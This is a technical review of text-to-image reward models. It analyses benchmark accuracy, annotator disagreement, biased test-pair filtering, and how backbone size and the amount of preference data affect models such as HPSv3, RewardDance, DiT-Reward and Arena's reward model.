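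Qwen3-VL-32B would score 71.0% on a test of only cross-generator pairs, but it scores 64.1% on the actual mix of cross-generator and same-generator pairs. This difference of about 7 points, with the same annotators and generators, is roughly half of PickScore's drop from HPDv2 to HPDv3. Hu and colleagues do not give this breakdown for the reward models, but a similar gap is likely because two images from one generator usually differ less than images from two different generators.

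The comparison also favors Gemini and GPT-5 because they see both images at once, whereas ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 score each image alone. Kao and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash both ways. It was right on 70.8% of pairs when it compared the two images directly. When it scored them one at a time, it was right on only 36.6% and gave equal scores to about half of all pairs. Counting each tie as half correct raises the 36.6% to 62.1%, not much better than HPSv3.

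Written criteria close most of this gap. Kao and colleagues used 256 preference pairs to learn a weighted list of criteria, called a rubric. A vision-language model estimates the probability that an image meets each criterion, and the weighted sum is the score. With the best rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 71.4% when scoring images one at a time, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B reached 62.5%. Scoring images one at a time is therefore not what limits HPSv3, since a vision-language model can do this well if it has suitable criteria and is capable enough to check them.

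### How human disagreement limits accuracy

Even a perfect reward model can't always match the labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer image A to image B. A perfect model gives A the higher score. If the label comes from one random person, it matches the model's choice 60% of the time. If it comes from a majority vote of nine people, it matches more often, because the larger group is more likely to reflect the general preference. For an odd number of voters n and a share p who prefer the better-liked image, the chance of a match is

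P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. For n = 9 and p = 0.6, the sum is 0.73.

| Share preferring the better-liked image | One voter | Three voters | Nine voters | Nineteen voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% | 81% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 90% | 97% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |

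Accuracy is hard to compare over time because stronger generators can produce closer pairs. If one image shows a hand with seven fingers, nearly everyone picks the other, but if both hands look right, people choose by taste. For example, an old test might use one person's label per pair, with half of the pairs splitting people 90 to 10 and the other half 60 to 40. A model that always picks the image most people prefer would score 75%. If three quarters of the pairs in a newer test split 60 to 40 and the rest 90 to 10, the same model would score 67.5%, even though its judgement is no worse.

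The highest achievable accuracy on Pick-a-Pic, where each label is one user's choice, is clearly low. Human annotators trying to predict these choices scored 68.0%. PickScore scored higher, at 70.5%, and so did HPSv3, at 72.8%, if Ma and colleagues used the same measure. A model trained on thousands of people's choices may predict a stranger's taste better than another person does. Further gains on a test like this will be hard to achieve, however good the reward model is.

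But agreement filters, which both HPDv3 and MMRB2 use, have the opposite effect. Suppose nine people vote on each pair and the researchers keep it only if at least eight agree. A pair that splits the public 60 to 40 passes about 7% of the time, compared with 77% for a pair that splits it 90 to 10. The filter therefore removes most close pairs, and even for the 60-to-40 pairs it keeps, the label matches the public's overall preference about 95% of the time.

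HPDv3 applies a 90% agreement threshold to the pairs its annotators labelled. If the test pairs also had to meet that threshold, the ceiling on accuracy is well above HPSv3's 76.9% and even further above the older models' 65%. Ma and colleagues also report higher average agreement for HPDv3 than for HPDv2, which does not support the idea that noisier labels caused the drop in accuracy.

On MMRB2, the ceiling is probably somewhat below the 95.3% agreement between annotators, because Hu and colleagues used the same three people's ratings to select the pairs and to calculate the agreement. If a pair splits the public 60 to 40, three people will still vote unanimously 28% of the time by chance, making the pair look uncontroversial. New annotators would agree less often. But HPSv3 would score far below even a ceiling of 85% or 90%, so human disagreement does not explain why reward models do so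 badly on this benchmark.

### Two images from one recent generator

RL fine-tuning and best-of-n selection both depend on choosing between samples from the same generator. *HPSv3++* (2026), which presents an extended version of HPSv3, tests this on Qwen-Image, a generator absent from HPSv3's training data. The researchers generated six images for each prompt and had annotators compare two at a time, judging aesthetic quality and text-following separately. HPSv3 agreed with the annotators on 74.5% of the aesthetic pairs and 73.3% of the text-following pairs. Its accuracy on HPDv3 was 76.9%, so the drop appears small.

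However, the researchers used HPSv3 to help select these pairs. After the human annotation, they ran HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B on every pair and removed those where both models' choices differed from the annotator's. Every removed pair would therefore have counted as an error for HPSv3. This reduced the aesthetic set from 164,000 pairs to about 117,000 and the text-following set from 145,000 to about 95,000.

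If HPSv3 was right on 74.5% of 117,000 aesthetic pairs, it was right on about 87,000, which is only 53% of the original 164,000. The same calculation for text-following gives 48%. Guessing would produce about the same results. Both estimates assume that this filter accounts for all the missing pairs and that it removed the same proportion of test pairs as of other pairs.

HPSv3 is probably more accurate than that. Two Qwen-Image samples for one prompt can be so alike that an annotator's choice between them is almost arbitrary, and arbitrary labels move any model's measured accuracy towards 50%. Some of the removed labels were presumably careless mistakes as well. HPSv3's true accuracy on aesthetics therefore lies between the unfiltered estimate of 53%, which counts noise as error, and the filtered 74.5%, which leaves out many of its real errors. That range is too wide to tell whether HPSv3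 can still judge a generator this strong.

The filter also distorts comparisons between reward models. On the remaining pairs, ImageReward scored 58.5% for aesthetics and 63.6% for text-following. The researchers did not use ImageReward to select the pairs, so part of HPSv3's 16-point lead on aesthetics comes from how they built the test.

### Ranking whole generators

Reward models look much better at ranking generators by their average scores. In a test of 11 generators, HPSv3's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with a human ranking. Kolors came first with an average score of 10.55, followed by FLUX.1-dev (10.43), Playground v2.5 (10.27) and Infinity (10.26). SDXL was eighth with 8.20, Stable Diffusion 3 tenth with 5.31 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 last with −0.24.

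The correlation is little evidence of how well HPSv3 ranks generators whose images it was not trained on. Its training data included images from at least five of the eleven generators, including Kolors and FLUX.1-dev, and people's choices between those images.

The correlation also depends little on the order of the top generators. HPSv3's scores for the first four lie within 0.29 points, so under the Bradley-Terry rule people would prefer the first to the fourth only 57% of the time. If the human ranking reversed these four and otherwise matched HPSv3's, the correlation would still be 0.91. A high correlation is easy to reach when generators vary widely in quality, and the range here extends down to a generator from 2022. Developers choosing between current generators need to distinguish those near the top. HPSv2 already had trouble with this, as it gave identical scores to Playground v2.5,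 Infinity and FLUX.1-dev.

Ma and colleagues also report a Kendall's correlation of 0.8222 for HPSv3. This is the number of pairs of generators that HPSv3 puts in the same order as the human ranking, minus the number it puts in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Eleven generators make 55 pairs, and no whole number of reversed pairs gives 0.8222. The value does fit ten generators with 4 of the 45 pairs reversed, so the researchers may have left one generator out.

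Stable Diffusion 3's low rank is surprising because it is the successor to SDXL. SDXL scores 2.89 points higher, which implies that people would choose its image about 95% of the time. It leads in all twelve prompt categories, by between 1.65 points in arts and 4.40 in transportation, so the gap isn't due to one weak subject. The overall correlation can't confirm that people agree with Stable Diffusion 3's rank, because it would still be about 0.95 if a single generator were placed three ranks too low.

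MMRB2 offers a partial check from human votes. Its annotators' choices give each generator a win rate:

| Generator | Win rate in MMRB2 | Average HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 60.4% | not scored |
| Imagen 4 | 57.4% | not scored |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 56.5% | not scored |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 54.3% | not scored |
| Imagen 3 | 49.2% | not scored |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.6% | 9.21 |
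| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 41.0% | 5.31 (Stable Diffusion 3) |
| FLUX | 36.8% | 10.43 (FLUX.1-dev) |

HPSv3 ranks FLUX first among the three generator families that appear in both rankings, but people rank it last. The HPSv3 scores imply that FLUX.1-dev would beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 77% of comparisons, yet Gemini has the higher win rate in MMRB2. The two rankings are not directly comparable. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is a later model than Stable Diffusion 3, and the FLUX versions may also differ. MMRB2's prompts put more weight on reasoning and written text, and its filters removed the clearest wins. Still, the reversal shows that HPSv3's order should not be treated as a general ranking of these generators. FLUX.1-dev may make more attractive pictures but still lose on difficult prompts.

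A model trained on up-to-date human labels can rank current generators well. Li and colleagues trained a judge on more than 130,000 images labelled by annotators with art-school training. On English prompts, its scores reached a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' ranking of 18 recent generators, close to its 0.92 on Chinese prompts. They also warn of "benchmark drift", in which automatic scores move away from human judgement as generators improve. Their result suggests that up-to-date labels could counter this drift, but it doesn't show how HPSv3 or PickScore would rank those 18 generators.

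### What a clean test would need

To find out whether stronger generators cause the errors, researchers would have to change only the generator. They could take a fixed list of prompts and make several images for each with Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image and a leading generator of 2026. One group of annotators, following the same instructions throughout, would then judge randomly chosen pairs from every generator, with both images in a pair coming from the same generator. Neither a reward model nor a vision-language model should decide which pairs stay in the test. About 2,000 pairs per generator would give each accuracy estimate a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

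The test would also have to measure how close the pairs are. Researchers could split the annotators into two groups, use one group's votes to estimate what share of people prefer each image, and take the label from the other group. For every generator, they could then compare accuracy on pairs with similar agreement, such as 70% to 80%. If a reward model were as accurate on these pairs for the newest generator as for Stable Diffusion 1.5, any overall drop would come from the larger number of close pairs, and new training data might help little. If its accuracy fell even on equally close pairs, the reward model would be misjudging the newer images, and new training data would be the obvious thing to try.

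The existing datasets each cover part of this design. MMRB2 has one set of annotators and same-generator pairs from eight generators, but only about 570 such pairs for image generation, an average of 72 per generator, with a margin of error of 11 points on each. The Qwen-Image data in *HPSv3++* has 5,720 test pairs for aesthetics and 4,465 for text-following, which is more than enough, but it covers a single generator, and HPSv3 was used in selecting the pairs. The raw annotations from before that selection, together with a similar set for an older generator such as SDXL, would provide most of the data this design needs.

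## Does a larger reward model agree better with people?

Larger reward models usually match people's choices more often, but the gain varies widely between studies, and most of the evidence concerns either how well images follow their text prompts or older images. In the most direct comparison, Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on three backbones with the same data and settings. One was a CLIP model with about 1 billion weights, and the other two were vision-language models from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL family.

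| Backbone | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPDv2 pairs | HPDv3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Enlarging the vision-language model from 2 to 7 billion weights raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on HPDv3 and by 4.6 to 9.2 points on the three older tests. Replacing CLIP with the 2-billion-weight model raised accuracy by only 2.8 points on HPDv3 and lowered it on the older tests, by as much as 4.5 points on ImageReward's pairs. A vision-language model therefore doesn't always predict people's preferences better than CLIP, even though it processes the prompt and the image together.

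Even with the new training data, the CLIP version did no better on HPDv3 than the older HPSv2 (65.3%). Small networks may lack the capacity to learn from such varied pairs, but the training settings could also explain the result. Ma and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, for all three backbones. Smaller networks often need a higher rate than larger ones, so a rate that suits the 7B model may have left the other two undertrained. Tuning the 2B model separately would show how much of the 10.6 points comes from size.

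The 72.8% for HPSv3 in the Pick-a-Pic column needs correcting. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, ran the published HPSv3 model on these pairs with the official Pick-a-Pic procedure and got 65.1%. Ma and colleagues, who reported the 72.8%, probably used a different measure. By the official one, HPSv3 is less accurate than PickScore (70.5%) and than the human annotators who tried to predict the users' choices (68.0%).

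### RewardDance, from 1 to 26 billion weights

Wu and colleagues at ByteDance tested a wider range of sizes. They trained a version of RewardDance from each of five models in InternVL, a family of openly available vision-language models. They then used RL with each version to fine-tune two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0.

RewardDance measured pairwise accuracy on two sets of pairs. The in-domain set contains 2,500 pairs held out from the training data. The out-of-domain set contains more than 4,000 pairs from public datasets, including those of ImageReward and HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2. To assess the generators, human evaluators checked whether the images for 240 prompts showed the key elements of each prompt, which gave an alignment score out of 100.

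| Reward model | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | FLUX.1-dev after RL | Seedream 3.0 after RL | Seedream 3.0 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

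The results in the last column involve no fine-tuning. The program starts several images from different noise and repeatedly continues only those the reward model scores highest. Because the generator doesn't change, this tests the reward model's scoring more directly than RL does.

Increasing the reward model's size beyond 1B helped Seedream much more than FLUX.1-dev. FLUX.1-dev gained 6.6 points in total, 3.7 with the 1B model and another 2.9 with larger ones. Seedream gained only 0.8 points with the 1B model and another 9.9 with larger ones.

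With 240 prompts, the 0.6-point gap between the 8B and 26B models on FLUX.1-dev is about one and a half prompts and could easily be chance. The 9.9-point gap on Seedream is about 24 prompts, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Results on GenEval, an automatic benchmark, support the finding that text-following improved. GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. Training with RewardDance raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.66 to 0.75 and Seedream's from 0.69 to 0.79, with Seedream's largest gain in counting (from 0.67 to 0.88). Wu and colleagues do not break these scores down by reward model size.

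### Five sizes in one model family

Accuracy does not rise steadily with model size. The 4B model is four points less accurate than the 2B model on the in-domain pairs, where the margin of error is just under 2 points. The 4B training run may have gone badly, but one result per size is not enough to tell how much a second run would have differed.

InternVL models of different sizes can also have different image encoders. In the second generation, the models up to 8B use an encoder of about 300 million weights, while the 26B model uses one of about 6 billion. If Wu and colleagues used that generation, the 26B model's nine-point jump in out-of-domain accuracy may come as much from better vision as from a larger language model.

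Wu and colleagues conclude that out-of-domain accuracy predicts the results of RL better than in-domain accuracy. This is true for Seedream, where out-of-domain accuracy and the alignment score rank the five reward models in the same order. For FLUX.1-dev, however, in-domain accuracy gives the right order, including the dip at 4B. The dip in FLUX.1-dev's score is only 0.2 points, so the match may be a coincidence, but five reward models are too few to tell.

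RewardDance calls these pairs "out-of-domain" because they differ from its training data, not because they come from stronger generators. ImageReward and HPS collected their images from early diffusion models, so the 80.9% shows that the largest reward model is good at judging images from early generators. The score is hard to compare even with HPSv3's results, because a score on a mixture of such datasets depends heavily on the proportions, which Wu and colleagues do not give. HPSv3's accuracy, for example, is almost 19 points lower on ImageReward's pairs than on HPSv2's.

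The alignment score also measures less than preference. In Wu and colleagues' example instructions, RewardDance has to judge whether the objects, written text, style and setting match the prompt, and the human evaluators checked much the same thing. A larger language model may be better at counting objects and following long prompts but no better at predicting which picture people like. Wu and colleagues leave aesthetics to future work. The preference data is private, so outside researchers cannot retrain the five models and test them on beauty or overall preference.

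### A smaller generator gained less

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Seedream 3.0 Lite, which has about a fifth as many weights as the full version. Replacing the 8B reward model with the 26B one raised Lite's alignment score from 65.5 to 67.3 and the full model's from 81.6 to 84.8. These gains removed about 5% of Lite's shortfall from a perfect score and about 17% of the full model's.

They suggest that larger generators need larger reward models to reach their full potential. Another explanation is that the smaller generator rarely produces a correct image for a difficult prompt, so even an excellent reward model has few good images to reward. FLUX.1-dev does not fit the pattern, since it has 12 billion weights but gained only 0.6 points from the same step, less than Lite did. Other differences between the generators, such as their earlier training, probably matter too.

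### Scoring heads, "yes" and reference images

Wu and colleagues argue that a scoring head prevents vision-language models from benefiting fully from size, and that using the probability of "yes" as the score works better. They compared three scoring methods with an 8B reward model. The table gives the generators' alignment scores after RL.

| How the reward model produces the score | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
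|---|---|---|
| Scoring head, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Probability of "yes", one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Probability of "yes", with a reference image | 73.0 | 81.6 |

Replacing the scoring head added 0.8 points for FLUX.1-dev and 0.3 for Seedream, and the reference image added 1.4 and 0.6, respectively. All four changes favour the new method, but each amounts to fewer than four of the 240 prompts.

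This comparison covers only one model size, so it can't show that a scoring head limits the benefit of larger models. HPSv3's results suggest that it doesn't, since HPSv3 has a scoring head and still gained 10.6 points on HPDv3 between 2B and 7B. RewardDance gained 5.6 points in-domain and 2.4 out-of-domain between 2B and 8B, though on different test pairs.

Training the 8B reward model to write out reasons for its verdicts raised Seedream's alignment score from 81.6 to 83.6. Seedream scored 83.6 when Wu and colleagues took the reference images from the two best of 16 candidates and 80.6 when they took them from the two worst, a difference of 3 points. More than tripling the size of the reward model, from 8B to 26B, added 3.2 points.

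It is unclear whether the 26B model had also learned to write reasons. If it had, it should be compared with the 8B model that scored 83.6, and the larger size accounts for only about 1.2 points.

### Gains that shrink or reverse

Other studies of vision-language reward models mostly find that larger models do better, but that the gains shrink as size increases. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) describes SpatialScore, which evaluates whether objects are in the positions specified in the prompt. Its pairwise accuracy rose from 89.1% with a 3B backbone to 95.8% with 7B and 97.3% with 32B. The step to 32B removed about a third of the remaining errors with more than four times as many weights, compared with more than half for the step from 3B to 7B. The researchers chose the 7B version for RL to save compute. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for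 Vision Generation* (2026) also reports steady but modest gains from larger backbones, with small versions already competitive.

Two studies, including *PromptEcho* (2026), used vision-language models to judge text-following without training them on preferences. *PromptEcho* fine-tuned the generator Z-Image with rewards from two sizes of Qwen3-VL. On a text-following benchmark, the generator's wins exceeded its losses by 26.8 percentage points with the 32B reward model and 18.3 points with the 8B model. The generator trained with the 32B model also scored better on three of four public measures.

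*Read It Back* (2026) tests even larger models, using a reward that relies on a model's ability to caption images. Within the Qwen3-VL family, increasing the reward model from 8B to 30B improved every reported measure of the fine-tuned generator, but increasing it to 235B made the results clearly worse. The researchers suspect that captioning ability stops improving at a moderate size, while larger models devote more of their capacity to reasoning and following instructions. Preference training might correct this, so the result does not mean that trained reward models would also get worse beyond 30B.

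Developers have continued to use larger backbones regardless. For example, the Arena reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* has a backbone with 27 billion weights.

### Using a generator as the judge

A diffusion generator can also serve as the backbone of a reward model. It has already learned how images relate to prompts, and like most diffusion models, it denoises latents, which are compressed grids of numbers that represent images. A separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), converts between latents and pixels. A reward model that scores latents directly can skip this conversion during RL.

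In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the reward model DiNa-LRM on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with about 2 billion weights. DiNa-LRM adds noise to an image's latent, because the generator was trained on noisy inputs, and runs the latent and the prompt through part of the generator. A small network then combines features from several of the generator's layers into a score.

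Noise hides detail, so the training formula makes preferences less certain as the noise level t rises from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise):

P = Φ((r1 − r2) / √(2(2t² + 0.01)))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If one image scores one point higher than another, the formula gives an 89% chance that people prefer it at t = 0.4 and a 73% chance at t = 0.8. The same gap in scores makes a preference less certain when the network has less of the image to judge. Letting the uncertainty vary with t, instead of fixing it, raised accuracy on HPDv2 from 78.7% to 82.1% but left accuracy on HPDv3 at about 75%.

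In Liu and colleagues' own test, DiNa-LRM scores 75.0% on HPDv3, close to HPSv3's 76.0%, though it was trained on about half as many pairs. It is much weaker on ImageReward's pairs (60.3% against 67.0%). Liu and colleagues also applied the same method to other backbones to find out whether a larger generator would make a better reward model. The averages in the table cover ImageReward, HPDv2, HPDv3 and GenAI-Bench, a set of votes on generated images.

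| Backbone | Weights | HPDv3 pairs | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2B | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 7B | 71.6% | 70.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12B | 72.6% | 69.9% |

The larger backbones did slightly worse, but Liu and colleagues caution that they did not tune these backbones. They used only the first 16 layers of Z-Image-Turbo and the first 19 of FLUX.1-dev, so much of the extra capacity may have gone unused. Using 20 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium instead of 8 raised the average from 68.1% to 72.8%, a larger difference than any between the backbones. The experiment shows that a bigger generator does not automatically make a better reward model, but it does not rule out a benefit from size. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the quality of the preference data limits these reward models more than the backbone does.

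### DiT-Reward and the case for larger generators

Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion four months later, in June 2026. Their reward model, DiT-Reward, uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion weights, and adds very little noise to the latent (t = 0.005). It averages the image features within each of four layers, joins the averages and passes them to a small scoring network. They trained it with the standard Bradley-Terry loss on the same mix of data as HPSv3, so comparing the two models mainly tests the backbone.

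| Reward model | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPDv2 pairs | HPDv3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-Reward, Medium (2.5B) | 57.9% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| DiT-Reward, Large, scoring network only | 57.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
| DiT-Reward, Large (8.1B) | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |
| HPSv3 (7B) | 66.8% | 65.1% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The Large version beats HPSv3 on all four tests, by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. Its lead over the Medium version is much larger, for example 6.1 points on HPDv3. For the second row, Yang and colleagues left the larger generator unchanged and trained only the scoring network, which has about 10 million weights. This version matches the fully trained Medium model, so the larger generator already contains much of the information needed to predict preferences. The middle and later layers are the most useful. A scoring network that used only the first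 layer reached 58.7% on HPDv3, while one that used a layer about two thirds of the way through reached 72.0%.

However, Yang and colleagues' Medium model is a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues got 75.0% on HPDv3 from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 3.5 points higher, which reduces the Large model's lead from 6.1 points to 2.6. The two teams used different training data, noise levels and scoring networks, so neither figure isolates the effect of size. Together, the results suggest that the larger backbone helps, but that better training can make up more than half of the difference.

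Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with DiT-Reward and, separately, with HPSv3. Two AI systems rated the images from 1 to 10 at 18 points during training. GPT-5's ratings averaged 7.41 for the DiT-Reward version and 7.18 for the HPSv3 version, and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 7.02 and 6.61. The DiT-Reward version did better on realism and detail but scored about 0.1 points lower on prompt match. GPT-5 had given the original generator 7.29, so by its ratings HPSv3 made the images worse on average over the run. Yang and colleagues did not report ratings by people, the obvious test of a preference model.

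### One latent space at a time

Scoring latents directly is fast but works only if the reward model and the generator use the same latent space. DiT-Reward scores a latent from Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 54 milliseconds, while HPSv3 takes 89 milliseconds to score the finished image. For images from other generators, DiT-Reward must first encode the pixels with its own VAE. It then takes 154 milliseconds and uses 27 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 gigabytes for HPSv3. Closed systems such as GPT Image 2 give users only the finished image, so their latents can't be scored directly.

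A latent reward model can work for generators closely related to its backbone. Liu and colleagues used DiNa-LRM, built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which shares its latent space. The fine-tuned model's images scored higher on PickScore, which was not used in the training. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the reward model would transfer to a generator with a different VAE. A developer who switches to a new latent space would have to train a new reward model or use the slower method of decoding images to pixels before scoring them.

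*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) extends this idea by scoring images while they are still mostly noise. The researchers left Stable Diffusion 3 Medium unchanged and trained 32 extra tokens and a small added branch to predict preferences at a noise level of 0.8. Their model beat other latent reward models, including DiNa-LRM, on three of four tests. Such early scores could help a program abandon poor images before finishing them, which would do more to save computation than to make the final judgement more accurate.

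### A newer backbone of similar size

A newer backbone does not guarantee better accuracy. *HPSv3++* replaced HPSv3's Qwen2-VL-7B backbone with its successor, Qwen3-VL-8B, before adding new data. Accuracy on HPDv3 rose slightly, from 76.9% to 77.6%, but on pairs of images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, it fell from 74.5% to 67.2% for aesthetics and from 73.3% to 67.4% for text-following.

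HPSv3 with the newer backbone scored much lower than the original at judging a modern generator, but the test favored the original. The filter used to select the test pairs had removed only pairs that the original HPSv3 got wrong. The newer version may have got some of those right, and it receives no credit for them.

If the test pairs are typical, the original HPSv3's lead of 7.3 points on the remaining 117,000 aesthetic pairs corresponds to about 8,500 correct answers. The newer version would make up for that by getting 18% of the 47,000 removed pairs right. For text-following, 11% would be enough. The newer backbone could therefore be the better judge on the unfiltered pairs, although some of the removed labels were probably mistakes that no reward model should match. Scoring both versions on the original annotations would show which agrees with them more often.

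## Does more preference data help, and which data?

More preference pairs make reward models better, but the measured gains are modest, and the choice of pairs seems to matter at least as much as their number. "More data" can mean more pairs, more generators, newer generators, or more annotators per label, and the main training sets differ in all four.

| Dataset | Pairs | Generators | Who decides each label | Newest generator |
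|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 | Stable Diffusion family | Recruited annotators | 2022 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 583,747 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and relatives | One app user | 2023 |
| HPDv2, training part | 645,090 | 4, plus photographs | One labeller | 2022 |
| HPDv3 | 1.17 million | 16, plus photographs | 9 to 19 annotators for new pairs | 2024 |
| HPDv3++ | 212,000 | 1 (Qwen-Image) | Annotators, with a check by two models | 2025 |
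| Arena votes | About 5 million | More than 100 | One visitor | 2026 |

HPDv3 has more pairs, more generators, newer images and more judgements per pair than HPDv2, so a better result with HPDv3 can't be credited to any one of these changes. Arena has the most pairs, the most generators and the newest images, but only one judgement per pair.

### Adding pairs of the same kind

Experiments that change only the amount of data give the clearest evidence. Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 items (probably prompts, since the dataset has 8,878 of them), and pairwise accuracy was 63.1%, 63.2%, 64.7% and 65.1%. Eight times as much data added 2 percentage points, about as much as replacing the CLIP backbone with BLIP added with the largest training set.

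The labels may explain why this curve is so flat. Two of the project's annotators agreed with each other on only 65.3% of pairs. If a share p of people prefers the better-liked image, two people agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Two annotators would agree 65.3% of the time if every pair of images split people 78 to 22, and a perfect reward model would then match one annotator's choice 78% of the time. They would also agree 65.3% of the time if people were unanimous on 31% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, but a perfect model would then match only 65.3% of choices. More data may therefore have been able to raise ImageReward's accuracy by 13 points or by almost nothing.

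Two other early experiments found that more data helps. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), halving the number of images per prompt lowered a reward model's accuracy on both training prompts and new ones. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that accuracy rose gradually with more pairs, although an AI model, rather than people, chose the preferred images.

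The number of pairs can overstate the amount of data. Ma and colleagues paired all the images for a prompt with each other, so the same image appears in many pairs. They limited HPDv3 to 50 images per prompt, whereas the older datasets often have more than 100.

### Arena's five million votes

Arena's reward model was trained on votes that visitors cast between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026. According to *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the researchers first removed careless voters and low-quality prompts, then used each remaining vote as one preference pair. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, and added a single layer that turns its output into a Bradley-Terry score. During training, they slightly changed the colours of every image and added faint noise to make the score less sensitive to such details.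 They trained the model for only one pass through the votes.

The researchers say more preference pairs bring further gains. To measure this, they fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev, a generator from Black Forest Labs, separately with versions of the reward model from four points in its training. The preference score was one of three rewards. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each fine-tuned generator's images with the original's on 1,000 prompts. The table's weight-update counts are calculated from the batch size of 1,032 pairs.

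| Votes used | Weight updates | Win rate against the original generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | about 100 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | about 480 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | about 5,400 | 64.2% |

The first version received only about ten weight updates, so its low win rate is weak evidence of what a model can learn from 10,000 pairs. Several passes over the same pairs might have closed part of the gap.

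The win rate hardly changed between 100,000 and 500,000 votes, then rose 3.1 percentage points with a further elevenfold increase in votes. The final win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The margin for the difference between two such rates is up to 3.5 points, though it's probably smaller here because both generators were tested on the same prompts. The researchers also ran each fine-tuning only once and used those prompts to pick the best of five saved generators. The gain is probably real, but four data points are too few to establish the "scaling law" in the paper's heading.

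All four versions of the reward model have the same 27B backbone, so a smaller model might have stopped improving earlier or done just as well. The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with PickScore, but it differs from Arena's model in its backbone as well as in the number, variety and age of its preference pairs.

Even the winner of that comparison depends on the judge. With Gemini as judge, FLUX.2-dev had a win rate of 64.2% after training with Arena's reward model and 58.1% after training with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as judge, PickScore did better, at 61.1% to 56.1% for Arena's model. On a second generator, Ideogram 4, both judges favoured Arena's model. The researchers do not report the pairwise accuracy of Arena's reward model, which would directly show how well it predicts people's choices after training on 5 million votes.

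### New data and a new backbone

Ma and colleagues kept the design of HPSv3 and changed only its training data.

| Training data | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPDv2 pairs | HPDv3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| HPDv2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| HPSv3's full mix | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

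Each of the three older datasets gave the best result of the three on its own test pairs. Size mattered much less. Pick-a-Pic has four times as many pairs as ImageReward, but training on it raised accuracy on HPDv3 by only 1.5 points more than training on ImageReward did.

The full mix beat HPDv2 alone by 10.3 points on the HPDv3 test. Some of this gain again comes from training on data similar to the test, because the mix includes 652,000 pairs of the kind in the test. On the older tests, the mix beat the best single dataset by 1.3 to 3.1 points. These smaller gains are better evidence that extra pairs help in general. Training on the mix also gave higher accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test than training on the full Pick-a-Pic dataset, even though the mix contains only about 60% as many Pick-a-Pic pairs.

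New data helped only in combination with a new backbone. HPSv2, which uses CLIP trained on HPDv2's data, scored 65.3% on the HPDv3 test. Replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B raised the score to 66.6%. CLIP trained on the new data mix scored 63.5%, possibly because of its training settings. Both changes together gave 76.9%, a gain that testing either one alone would not have revealed.

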